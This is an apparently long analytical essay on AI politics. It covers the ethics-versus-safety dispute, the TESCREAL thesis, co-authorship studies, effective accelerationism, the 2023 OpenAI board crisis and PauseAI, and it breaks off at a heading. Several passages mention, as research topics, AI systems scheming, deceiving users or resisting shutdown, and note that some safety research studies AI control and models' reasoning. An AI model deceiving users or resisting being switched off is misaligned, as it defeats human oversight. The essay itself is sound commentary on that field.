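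Prominent people on the safety side also set themselves apart from the ethics camp by ranking the risks. *Whose Safety?* quotes Tegmark, asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, as saying that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that smarter machines replacing people was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. This ranking is reasonable if extinction is fairly likely. Bristow and colleagues trace the dispute partly to disagreement over that likelihood, since the ethics camp considers uncontrollable AI a negligible risk for the foreseeable future. People who share that view are likely to hear Hinton's answer as an excuse to ignore discrimination.

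Insults made the split worse. According to Bristow and colleagues, people in the safety camp dismissed ethics concerns as "pet issues" or a fight over status, while people in the ethics camp called language models "spicy autocorrect" and compared fear of AI to religion. Bristow and colleagues withheld some references to protect individuals, so readers can't judge how common such remarks were.

Many of the letter's signatories fit neither stereotype. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, questioned 37 expert signatories and summarised the answers in Communications of the ACM. Many neither expected nor advocated a pause, and many were not mainly worried about existential risk. They signed to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, to hurry regulators or to alert the public. Their worries included misinformation, lost jobs,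 the power of large companies, abusive working conditions in data labelling and environmental damage, which are largely the concerns of the letter's critics. The 37 can't represent all of the more than 30,000 signatories, but their answers show that signing the letter was poor evidence of longtermist beliefs.

### The TESCREAL thesis

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres expanded the reply's short attack on longtermism into a theory of where AI safety came from. Their article in *First Monday* grouped seven overlapping ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation of a sudden explosion in machine intelligence), cosmism (a vision of merging with technology and spreading through space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

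The argument begins with the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who ranked people by supposed intelligence and wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. According to Gebru and Torres, transhumanists kept this goal but replaced selective breeding with technology. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. The later ideologies grew out of transhumanism and kept its high regard for intelligence. Their followers promise a utopia built by superhuman machines and also fear an apocalypse caused by them. Gebru and Torres therefore place people who warn about AI and people who race to build it in the same intellectual tradition, since fear of a dangerous machine can become a reason to build a safe one first.

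They conclude that the old eugenicists' prejudices survive in the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any intellectual task, and that talk of "safety" helps companies evade accountability. They also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the link to eugenics. Engineers test a product against its purpose, they say, and nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything because it has no defined purpose. They therefore argue that researchers should build systems for specific tasks.

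Some of this history is uncontroversial, including the field's early ties to the Extropians and its reliance on effective altruist donors. Safety researchers object that the thesis condemns the field for its origins, when preventing a catastrophe would be worthwhile whatever else the people calling for it believed. Bristow and colleagues report that safety researchers find the thesis unfair, and that some people inside and outside their camp think it conflates distinct ideas.

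This objection is right about factual claims. Whether a powerful AI would resist being switched off does not depend on who first asked the question. Rejecting ideas because of their lineage would also rule out too much, including statistical methods that researchers use to measure bias in algorithms. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", introduced the statistical idea of correlation, and Karl Pearson, a professor of eugenics, developed it.

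Lineage matters more where a claim rests on values or on the judgement of a small group. No experiment can show how much weight trillions of possible future people should have, so it is fair to ask where the priority given to them came from and whom it leaves out. A critic still has to show that a particular person holds the view. According to Bristow and colleagues, the critics acknowledge that they do not know how widely AI developers endorse these ideologies. The thesis is also of limited use for explaining factions. It may help explain why accelerationists and their opponents both expect superhuman AI to transform the world, but not why some want to hurry and others want to stop.

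In November 2026, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro used the thesis in *Whose Safety?* to explain a pattern in published research. They had a language model sort 69,290 conference papers by title and abstract. Of 2,182 papers on AI safety, 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities. About 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Silva and Oduro attribute the neglect of anti-Blackness to the field's intellectual roots.

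Their definitions account for some of this pattern, as they acknowledge, because they assigned most work on social bias to ethics from the start. They therefore also checked the vocabulary of the 254 papers that focused on race, and found only 3 that described racial harm in the language of safety. The gap in subject matter is real, but its cause is unclear because ordinary specialisation would produce the same counts. One result fits the ideological explanation badly. Only 28 papers, or 1.3 per cent of the safety total, dealt with controlling AI, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Researchers driven by apocalyptic beliefs would presumably write about these topics more often, although much of that work appears outside these conferences.

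### How far apart the researchers are

The best-known measurement of the split is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list, averaged the scores for each author, and drew a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the selected papers. Their main result is that 83.1 per cent of co-authorship ties join two people from the same group, a share they report as homophily.

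Chance alone would produce many ties within each group. If a share p of researchers work on safety, the rest work on ethics, and everyone chooses co-authors at random, the expected share of within-group ties is p² for safety plus (1 − p)² for ethics. That total is 50 per cent for equal groups and 58 per cent for a 70/30 split. Roytburg and Miller count 1,233 authors who wrote only on safety and 1,003 who wrote only on ethics, which makes p about 0.55 and the baseline 50.5 per cent. The observed share is about two thirds of the way from this baseline to complete separation, whereas institutions within AI safety barely favoured partners of their own type.

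This calculation leaves out the 2,328 authors, 51 per cent of the total, who wrote on both subjects. The paper does not explain how the homophily figure treats them. It must count at least some of them on one side, because a paper written jointly by a safety author and an ethics author would make at least one of them mixed. But the separate homophily figures that Roytburg and Miller report for each field, 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics, imply that about 55 per cent of the ends of ties belong to safety, which again gives a baseline just above 50 per cent.

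A more serious problem is that the labels and the ties come from the same papers. Two people who write together share that paper's score, so their labels tend to match automatically, especially if each has written only two or three papers. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling breaks this link and so can't correct for it. A fairer test would label authors by their university departments, or by the papers they wrote with other people. The 83.1 per cent figure probably overstates how separate the two fields are, though by how much is unclear.

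Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and counted how many ran through the best-connected people.

| Measure | Observed | With labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest safety–ethics chains that run through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest safety–ethics chains that run through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
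| Safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Most of this seemingly fragile dependence on the top 1 per cent, about 46 people, comes from the shape of the whole network and has little to do with the quarrel. Nearly as many of the chains would pass through the same people if the labels were assigned at random. The five-step figure is better evidence of distance between the fields, but only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics are that close. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

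The study's "safety" category is also very broad. Silva and Oduro compared its labels with their own and found that only 27 per cent of the safety papers they could match fitted their narrower definition, which centres on highly capable systems. Most of the others dealt with reliability or general machine learning. Agreement was 81 per cent for ethics papers. The network therefore shows that ethics researchers are somewhat separate from technical researchers of many kinds, and it is weaker evidence about the community that grew up around LessWrong.

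### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

The ethics camp's most practical objection to talk of extinction is that it draws attention, money and talent away from people whom AI is already harming. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about public attention in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, published in *PNAS* in 2025. They registered their analysis plans in advance. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and then rated their concern about various risks.

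The catastrophic headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more to begin with. This is good evidence against the idea that the public can worry about only one kind of AI risk. However, reading a few headlines in a survey is different from seeing years of news coverage, and survey participants can rate every risk as serious, while legislators have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. The critics whom Bristow and colleagues describe were complaining mainly about regulators, academics and funders, whom the experiments did not test.

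*Whose Safety?* reports that safety research grew from 0.5 per cent of accepted conference papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. Over the same years, ethics stayed between 5 and 7 per cent, and the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 because the conferences were growing. Ethics might have grown faster without competition from safety. It lost ground at the large machine learning and language conferences, where safety had 6.4 per cent of papers in 2025 and ethics 4.2 per cent.

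Company policy gives the charge more support. Silva and Oduro note that AI companies' safety frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most contain no trigger for discrimination. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. It is uncertain whether the other companies would have adopted such triggers if nobody had mentioned extinction. But Bristow and colleagues explain that companies have a reason to prefer the distant risk, because warnings about it make their products sound powerful and let them call for regulation of future systems while avoiding rules on copyright, privacy and pay. Some people in the ethics camp want safety advocates to acknowledge this before any reconciliation.

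### Bridging problems instead of worldviews

Bristow and colleagues hoped to improve relations between the camps, partly by encouraging people to say when they agree with the other side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, have a more modest aim. They describe four ways of handling the dispute: trying to discredit the other side, refusing to discuss the differences, sharing conferences while working separately, and "critical bridging", or mapping the disagreements openly and cooperating where possible. They propose connecting the problems the two camps work on without trying to reconcile their communities or worldviews, hoping that joint work will bring the communities closer later.

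Two researchers compared 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers, to find problems the fields share. One of them read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk and of remedy. Both fields study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data and malicious use. There were also large differences between them. Ethics researchers often involve affected people in their studies, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor models' written reasoning, a method that was absent from the ethics papers.

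The language of the two fields has also become more similar over time, mainly because safety papers have come to sound more like ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike. Researchers in the two fields can also study the same topic for different reasons. An ethics researcher may want an explanation that a rejected loan applicant can use to appeal, while a safety researcher wants to see whether a model is planning to deceive its users, and the same software might not help both.

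Even if the camps leave their worldviews aside, their disagreements about the future and about whose harm matters most will return whenever somebody has to divide a budget. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that some goals may be incompatible, and that confrontation can be useful where compromise would weaken regulation. Their approach works best on problems where each camp needs something that the other has. For example, Roytburg and Miller suggest a joint benchmark that would require a model both to resist users' attempts to get around its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly.

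Silva and Oduro's survey includes another problem that both groups could work on. Several studies have found that toxicity filters and alignment training, both meant to make AI safer, harm speakers of African American English, and all of these studies were published as ethics research. Safety researchers know how to build and retrain such filters, and ethics researchers know how to find out whom the filters harm, so they could fix the filters together without first agreeing on how likely extinction is.

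## Effective accelerationism and the OpenAI crisis of 2023

The ethics and safety camps disagreed about which harms mattered most, but both wanted governments to restrain AI companies. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began partly as a joke among people who wanted the opposite. In May 2022 a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere" and invited others to join. *Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova's early 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, records the replies. Several people asked what e/acc was, the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become a buzzword, and Timnit Gebru called its followers "absolutely bonkers". Jezos later admitted that the announcement was something of a "shitpost", a deliberately silly provocation.

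### The argument from physics

That July, the pseudonymous Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the doctrine in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a quickly assembled list of points. Their argument starts with the origin of life and draws on what the physicist Jeremy England calls dissipative adaptation, the idea that matter with a steady supply of energy can rearrange itself to absorb and use more of it. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe strongly favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and converts it to entropy (roughly, disorder). They treat evolution as a special case, because living things do this well and do more of it as they multiply. They see intelligence as a faster form of the same process, because a mind can spot a new source of energy within its own lifetime.

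The second part of the argument is about markets. People form larger units, such as companies and states, which compete for resources. Under capitalism, resources tend to go to the units most useful to civilisation, so Jezos and bayeslord regard capitalism as a form of intelligence. They support this with the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variation in fitness among its members. By analogy, an economy in which many companies try different things should improve faster than one in which regulators make them alike. Regulators also work with simple models of a chaotic system they can't fully observe.

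The last part turns this description into a duty to follow the "will of the universe" and help civilisation grow and capture energy on ever larger scales. On this view, growth is good in itself, whoever benefits, and the growing civilisation need not be human. Jezos identified as a post-humanist and expected intelligence to leave biology behind to spread to the stars.

The physics is much weaker support than it looks. In simplified form, the theorem behind dissipative adaptation compares a process with the same process run backwards:

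P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy that the process produces and k is a constant. The equation explains why broken eggs don't reassemble themselves. To compare two different outcomes, A and B, that could follow from the same starting point, one has to divide one such equation by another:

P(start→A) / P(start→B) = [P(A→start) / P(B→start)] × e^((ΔS_A − ΔS_B)/k)

Outcome A can produce more entropy than outcome B and still be less likely, if the term in square brackets is small enough. The equation also contains nothing about intelligence, and a burning forest turns energy into entropy far faster than a living one. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* identifies the supposed principle as the core of e/acc and calls it "somewhat memetically sticky". That stickiness may explain its popularity better than the physics does.

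The argument from Fisher's theorem has a different weakness, because selection improves a population only if the population survives its failures. Thousands of start-ups can try bad ideas because the bankruptcy of one leaves the others in business. The AI safety camp fears a mistake that nobody would survive, and variation doesn't protect against that. Jezos and bayeslord reply that "zombie" intelligences, which have no consciousness, would lose out to conscious ones. They give no evidence for this, and most people would take little comfort in humanity being replaced by a conscious machine.

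Even if e/acc's physics were correct, it would not show that anyone ought to help the universe along. A commenter on the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. A commenter on *The slow death of the accelerationist*, a 2026 LessWrong post, objected that if everything people do is part of nature, then so are altruists and regulators, and e/acc needs to explain why thermodynamics produced them.

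### Nick Land and older forms of optimism

Jezos and bayeslord acknowledge in a note that the British philosopher Nick Land had already described capitalism as a form of intelligence. Land was the dominant figure in the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, which the philosopher Sadie Plant set up at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. According to Philosophy for Life's *Accelerationism, amphetamine philosophy, and the Death Trip*, the unit was little more than a piece of paper on a door, and its members mixed science fiction with French philosophy and created accelerationism. In 2012 Land combined accelerationism with the anti-democratic politics of the blogger Curtis Yarvin.

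Land also wrote about "hyperstitions", fictions that help make themselves true. Gane and Burrows (2026), in *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, give the example of cyberspace, a fictional idea that attracted the investment needed to build it. A slogan such as "accelerate" is meant to work similarly. Gane and Burrows trace affinities between Land's circle and Silicon Valley but don't claim that the ideas caused what the industry did. That caution is sensible, because few founders of AI companies have cited Land.

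Land and e/acc differ mainly in mood. In Land's writing, capital escapes human control and does not benefit people. Jezos and bayeslord kept the runaway process but celebrated it, though it is unclear why a process that the universe favours would need supporters. Writers who know the older tradition were unimpressed. *The no-human future* (2026), an essay by a scholar of Land's work, complains that "terrorists and tech bros alike" treat accelerationism as a weapon when Land had glimpsed something darker. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) dismisses e/acc as a rebranding of market optimism for the age of AI.

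That optimism had a history in Silicon Valley. According to Asparouhova, the technology industry lost much of its public admiration after the 2016 US election, and its members looked for new ways to justify their work. Some became critics of social media, while others read Land and Yarvin. A third group followed the economist Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison, who in 2019 called for a new study of how progress happens. Their "progress studies" led to campaigns for housing, clean energy and faster science. Effective accelerationism shares their belief that institutions obstruct innovation, but offers far fewer proposals. Asparouhova is sympathetic to e/acc and presents it as a needed corrective to years of gloom, but she observes that it was clearer about what it opposed than what it supported.

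### An identity made from opponents

E/acc mainly opposed AI safety and effective altruism, and its name was a jab at the altruists. Its founders thought that nobody could calculate how to do the most good, and that competition would produce the answer. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* treats both e/acc and effective altruism as a veneer over the industry's usual impulses. This is a plausible account of investors who adopted e/acc, but it explains less about anonymous engineers who earned nothing from it.

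Anyone, from an anonymous user with few followers to a billionaire, could join in seconds by adding "e/acc" to their display name or bio. Studio Dirt quoted a user who called such labels "pronouns for tech people", an apt comparison because strangers could tell from the label how to treat the person displaying it. Asparouhova lists Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan and the science investor Jim O'Neill among the prominent people who took notice, some of whom added the label.

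Memes served a similar purpose in public. DT Next's *The Automation Race* describes a late 2023 party called "Keep AI Open", where a banner read "Accelerate or Die" and the musician Grimes played for a mostly young, mostly male crowd. Earlier that year, Grimes had warned e/acc's founders that they were frightening people at nonprofits into demanding regulation, which, if true, meant the movement was helping to create its own opposition.

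Followers of e/acc called their opponents "decels". The word's ending recalls "incel", a term for resentful men without sexual partners. The insult could apply to someone who wanted an international ban on superhuman AI, a researcher who wanted independent audits, an environmentalist who favoured lower consumption or a cautious manager at Google. These people have little in common, but the label let e/acc's followers treat them as one enemy.

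It also hid some agreement. Bayeslord wrote that e/acc did not oppose alignment research, which was "valuable work", but wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". A moderate safety researcher could agree with the point about alignment research. In an informal Twitter poll, people who identified with e/acc split about evenly between left and right, so their shared dislike of decels helped unite them, as a political programme normally would.

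### Andreessen's manifesto

In October 2023 Andreessen brought these ideas to a much larger audience with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He argued that technology is the main source of growth, that growth is the source of nearly everything else people value, and that markets are the best way to direct both. He concluded that slowing AI down would cause deaths, because AI will save lives, and he called deaths that it could have prevented "a form of murder".

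Andreessen, a leading investor, named Jezos and bayeslord among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism and borrowed Land's phrase "techno-capital machine". But he insisted that this machine was pro-human, and he largely dismissed the idea that successors might replace people. He listed existential risk, tech ethics, and trust and safety among the ideas he considered hostile. This grouped the AI ethics and safety camps together seven months after the pause letter, when relations between the two were badly strained.

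The murder argument assumes, without saying so, that there is no real chance that hurrying AI development will kill a large number of people. If there is such a chance, the deaths that haste might cause have to be weighed against those that delay might cause. Andreessen considered the danger imaginary, so he saw nothing to weigh. He also had a financial interest in the question, because his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies.

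### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI was unusual in that the board of a nonprofit controlled a profit-seeking company and had a duty to humanity rather than to investors. Within days nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned. He was back five days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

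The board had given almost no explanation, so journalists and social media users supplied one. According to Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, the media presented the affair as a fight between effective altruists who wanted to slow AI down and accelerationists who wanted to speed it up. This account had some basis, since two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and a third, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, helped lead its work on controlling superhuman AI. Citation Needed reports that "effective accelerationism", a movement known for its jokes, entered mainstream conversation during this crisis.

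The board said it removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Emmett Shear, the board's choice for interim chief executive, had himself called for slower AI development, but he said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that OpenAI's new board hired reached a similar conclusion in March 2024 and blamed a breakdown of trust.

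Much more evidence emerged in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Sutskever testified that he had considered acting against Altman for at least a year before the vote, Reuters reported. At the board's request, he had assembled evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying". According to Marketing AI Institute, Sutskever sent the resulting 52-page memo only to the independent directors because he feared Altman would make the discussions "disappear". In testimony covered by Fortune (2026), Toner also described a pattern of behaviour that included resistance to the board's oversight.

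Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer during the crisis, testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, and that she did not believe this was true. She also said Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", in testimony quoted by the Khaleej Times (2026). Altman rejected the charge that he had fostered a "toxic culture of lying" and described himself as honest, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

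Sutskever and Murati testified two and a half years after Altman's dismissal, when they had reputations to protect and had both founded rival companies. The jury's decision doesn't settle who was right, because the case was about OpenAI's departure from its original purpose (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Sutskever's memo is better evidence of the board's motives, because he wrote it before the dismissal and did not expect the public to read it. On its opening page, he accuses Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other, but not of building AI too fast.

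Safety was still relevant, though. The Mendocino Voice (2026) quotes McCauley as saying that directors had "real doubts" about what Altman told them, just when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. A board meant to stop dangerous projects has to rely on what the chief executive says about them. The directors could therefore have questioned Altman's honesty out of concern for safety, without being part of a campaign to slow AI down.

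The best evidence for the factional story comes from the days after the dismissal, when OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a merger. It would have put Anthropic's founders in charge of the company they had left partly over safety. According to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, Sutskever testified that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement". Toner publicly denied having arranged the call about the merger and disputed Sutskever's recollection that other directors supported the idea. The talks show where some people looked for help once the company was falling apart, but they are weak evidence of why those people had acted earlier.

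Other facts fit the story badly. Altman was hardly an e/acc follower, since he had signed a statement that May on the risk of extinction from AI. Sutskever signed the employees' letter three days after voting to dismiss Altman, and staff who worked on safety signed it too. The employees had friends at the company, and many expected to sell shares soon at a high price. Loyalty and money explain their near-unanimity better than a conversion to accelerationism does.

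The story spread anyway. Whether or not it was true, it led people who had never heard of e/acc to believe that there were two sides and that one had just won. The Mendocino Voice reports that directors heard Altman and Greg Brockman were calling employees to say there had been an "evil coup". Both that phrase and the factional story turned a question about Altman's conduct into one about whose side people were on.

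### How people in the industry talked about it

Researchers have also used the crisis to study how people imagine AI. In *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy*, Stanusch and Rogers (2026) examined posts on LinkedIn and X for imaginaries, which are shared visions of a technology's future that are broader than a single story but less fixed than an ideology.

In December 2023, the researchers searched LinkedIn for Altman's name, his hashtag and mentions of his account, and collected 1,900 posts. They mapped which hashtags appeared together, then read ten posts from each major cluster and the 50 posts mentioning Altman's account with the most engagement. X had closed its research access, so they used six Google searches, such as "AI safety", "AI ethics" and "AI harms", to find 101 organisations, and looked for up to three staff accounts at each. This gave them 1,700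 posts, of which about 280 mentioned Altman or OpenAI. They mapped who had reposted whom and read the most popular posts from the leading accounts in each cluster.

They attribute three imaginaries to the AI industry. In longtermism, a machine more capable than people is coming, and humanity must either align it or prepare for extinction. Their account of longtermism draws partly on Gebru and Torres, who proposed the TESCREAL thesis. Techno-hagiography, named after the writing of saints' lives, portrays Altman as a lone genius who returns from exile in triumph. Regulatory ambivalence combines calls for rules with doubt that governments are competent to make them.

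Stanusch and Rogers connect these visions to two tactics. Premediation makes a future seem already here, so that objections to present technology look small. Claims that Altman's return is a new page in history, or that superintelligence is nearly here, draw attention away from what OpenAI's products are doing now. Preclusion means admitting that a problem exists but presenting the industry as the best party to solve it. Posts in the regulatory ambivalence cluster did this by arguing that the technology sector should improve its own governance to avoid another such crisis.

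Two opposing visions also appeared on X. One held that governments must regulate urgently because companies can't regulate themselves, and the other focused on racism and the dominance of white men in the industry. The researchers conclude that the industry's monopoly over the future is not yet complete. Neither platform had any noticeable discussion of AI's effects on the climate or on workers.

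The two tactics are useful ideas, especially preclusion, which describes much of what AI companies say to legislators. The comparison between platforms is weaker. Stanusch and Rogers built the X sample from organisations found by searching for terms such as "AI justice" and "AI harms", which favoured critics of the industry, while their keyword search on LinkedIn had no such slant. Accelerationism is also missing from their list of imaginaries because the sampling missed pseudonymous accounts such as Beff Jezos, which don't appear on organisations' staff pages. Many people who praised Altman on LinkedIn were advertising courses or looking for work, and may have helped the industry without belonging to it or following any tactic.

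Their longtermism category also combines people who feared superhuman AI with people who were excited about it. This makes sense for studying what the industry draws attention to, since both groups talk about the future. But the category cannot distinguish a follower of Yudkowsky from a follower of Jezos, which was the distinction the press thought it saw in the crisis.

### Buterin's middle way and the naming of Verdon

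Ten days after Altman's dismissal, Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed an alternative called d/acc. The "d" stands mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation, democracy and differential progress. Buterin agreed with Andreessen that technology has been enormously good for people and that delay has costs. He thought AI was an exception, because it might become more capable than humanity and might let a few people control everyone else. He wanted to speed up technologies that favour defenders over attackers. Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024) lists some of the fields d/acc covered a year later, including computer security, protection against pandemics and tools for judging what is true.

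As an identity, d/acc was clever because it let people who liked building things keep the "/acc" suffix while rejecting e/acc's recklessness, and it gave them projects to work on. But it is closer to AI safety than its name suggests. In January 2025 Buterin proposed that governments develop the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 per cent or more for a year or two at a critical moment. Most people in e/acc would call that a decel policy. His approach also requires someone to judge which technologies are defensive, which is hard when the same biology can be used to make a vaccine or a pathogen.

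On 1 December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and now ran Extropic, a start-up designing computer hardware for AI. Verdon posted a photograph of himself under his real name the next day. The revelation removed some of e/acc's mystique and showed that its founder had a stake in what he had been promoting. But his stated beliefs, such as that humanity is a temporary form of intelligence, go well beyond what would help sell chips, so business was probably not his only motive.

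### What remains of the label

By 2026 few people used the e/acc label. *The slow death of the accelerationist* puts e/acc's peak in the summer of 2024 and considers it mostly dead. It argues that believing in AI stopped making a person distinctive once everyone agreed that AI mattered. Another 2026 post, *What is up with e/acc*, which LessWrong users discussed, suggests that e/acc may barely have existed. On this view, opponents exaggerated its importance because it annoyed them, journalists needed someone to quote against AI safety, and trolls enjoyed playing the villain. The post notes that a recent documentary on AI gave Verdon perhaps more screen time than any other optimist.

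The LessWrong comments on *What is up with e/acc* offer some specific evidence about whether e/acc was a real movement, although the site is popular with opponents who might like to think it never was. One person recalled large e/acc meetups in London that had stopped, though smaller ones continued under other names. Another pointed out that followers had nothing to do except post. A self-described e/acc replied that the group was real but decentralised, and that its members disagreed about a great deal.

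The e/acc label now mainly describes a position in debates. In April 2026 Andreessen's firm, a16z, posted *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, in which Verdon and Buterin argued over whether anyone can or should steer AI. a16z crypto's summary of the episode, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, still presents e/acc and d/acc as two competing visions. Verdon still runs Extropic.

Some of the people who had taken an interest in e/acc went into politics. O'Neill became deputy health secretary in 2025, and Andreessen became a major donor to Leading the Future, the super PAC at the center of the Tech Right's election network. They kept the idea that regulation is the main danger but mostly dropped the thermodynamics and the post-human successors. One commenter on LessWrong placed Andreessen, Tan and David Sacks in a large group of people who expect AI to bring the usual benefits of technology, such as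 better medicine and a stronger economy. That seems right, so "absorbed" only partly describes what happened to e/acc. Investors opposed regulation long before 2022, and e/acc gave them a livelier way to argue against it.

### Whether e/acc was a counter-movement

Meyer and Staggenborg set three conditions for a counter-movement: the first movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten someone's interests, and political allies are available. The main difficulty with applying the first condition is that e/acc appeared ten months before the pause letter. The notes of July 2022 partly resolve this, because Jezos and bayeslord were already attacking "anti-AGI factions" of effective altruism and "AGI alarmists" four months before ChatGPT came out. They evidently knew about AI safety and disliked its influence, which was growing; the FTX Future Fund had opened with a great deal of money that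 February. However, the notes don't mention the fund or any other specific success, and most of their complaints are about regulation and central planning in general. The condition fits e/acc's later growth better, because e/acc became prominent after the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023.

The leaders had clear interests under threat, since Verdon had an AI hardware company and Andreessen had investments. Yet Asparouhova observes that many of the technologists who took up e/acc did not work in AI, so a pause would have done them little harm. They stood to lose the standing of their profession, which had been falling since 2016. If status counts as an interest, they also meet the condition of having threatened interests, but then it is hard to think of an opposition that would not.

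When e/acc began in May 2022, no party or government had taken up its cause, and the investors who later promoted it were not yet involved. By 2025 accelerationists had allies in the White House, but e/acc itself was fading. The theory therefore better explains why an industry campaign grew than why a few anonymous people started posting.

E/acc's followers may never have formed a movement. They had a name, a shared enemy and a stronger sense of "we" than many movements have, and some took part unpaid for years. But they did not march, strike, boycott or petition, and there was seldom any collective action for members to join. Defenders could answer that posting is how people now take part in politics, and that changing what engineers find embarrassing is a real achievement. Even so, "subculture" better describes e/acc between 2022 and 2024. It had its own slang, jokes and parties, and people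 could leave by removing "e/acc" from their online profiles. The opposition to AI regulation that outlasted it comes from companies and investors, who have lobbyists and don't need a subculture to sustain their opposition.

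## PauseAI, Stop AI and the turn to public protest

Followers of effective accelerationism had little to do except post online. By 2023, a few of the people they called "decels" were protesting outside AI companies with placards. Public protest was a bigger step for the AI safety camp than for most causes, because its members had always preferred to persuade people in private. They took jobs at AI companies, advised governments or wrote for think tanks.

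Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* recounts the successes of this "inside game". President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that required some transparency from developers, the British government set up an institute to test advanced models, and the European Union included testing requirements in its 2024 AI Act. But Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. Gains that depend on a few sympathetic officials can disappear when those officials leave, which is one of the better reasons for trying another approach.

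### PauseAI and its American namesake

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, the pause letter inspired PauseAI's demand for a temporary halt to training the most powerful general AI systems. PauseAI grew into a network of national and local groups, most of them tiny at first. Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK, told Foot that only he and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, turned up to its first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office (*Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, 2026). Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, once said that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

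PauseAI US is separate from PauseAI, with its own leaders and strategy, although the two worked closely together in the early days. In 2026 it mainly sent volunteers to meet congressional staff in the members' home districts. Elmore, a former animal welfare activist, publicly rebukes people in the AI safety camp who work for AI companies or cooperate with them. Both organisations have lost goodwill over these rebukes, because few outsiders notice that the two are separate.

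The division is a problem for the international network because the most advanced AI comes from the United States and, to a lesser extent, China, and the network operates in neither. Its volunteers answer that other governments can push the two powers towards a treaty. Australia, for instance, is an American ally and a large trading partner of China. That is possible, but an Australian politician who agrees with PauseAI has much less influence over the decision than an American one.

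ControlAI, an offshoot of the AI start-up Conjecture, also dates from 2023 and is extremely critical of the traditional AI safety organisations and their main funder. It runs polished advertising campaigns and lobbies politicians instead of holding demonstrations, which makes it closer to an interest group than to a social movement. It persuaded members of both houses of the British Parliament to sign a statement about the risk of extinction.

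### Stop AI's break over illegal action

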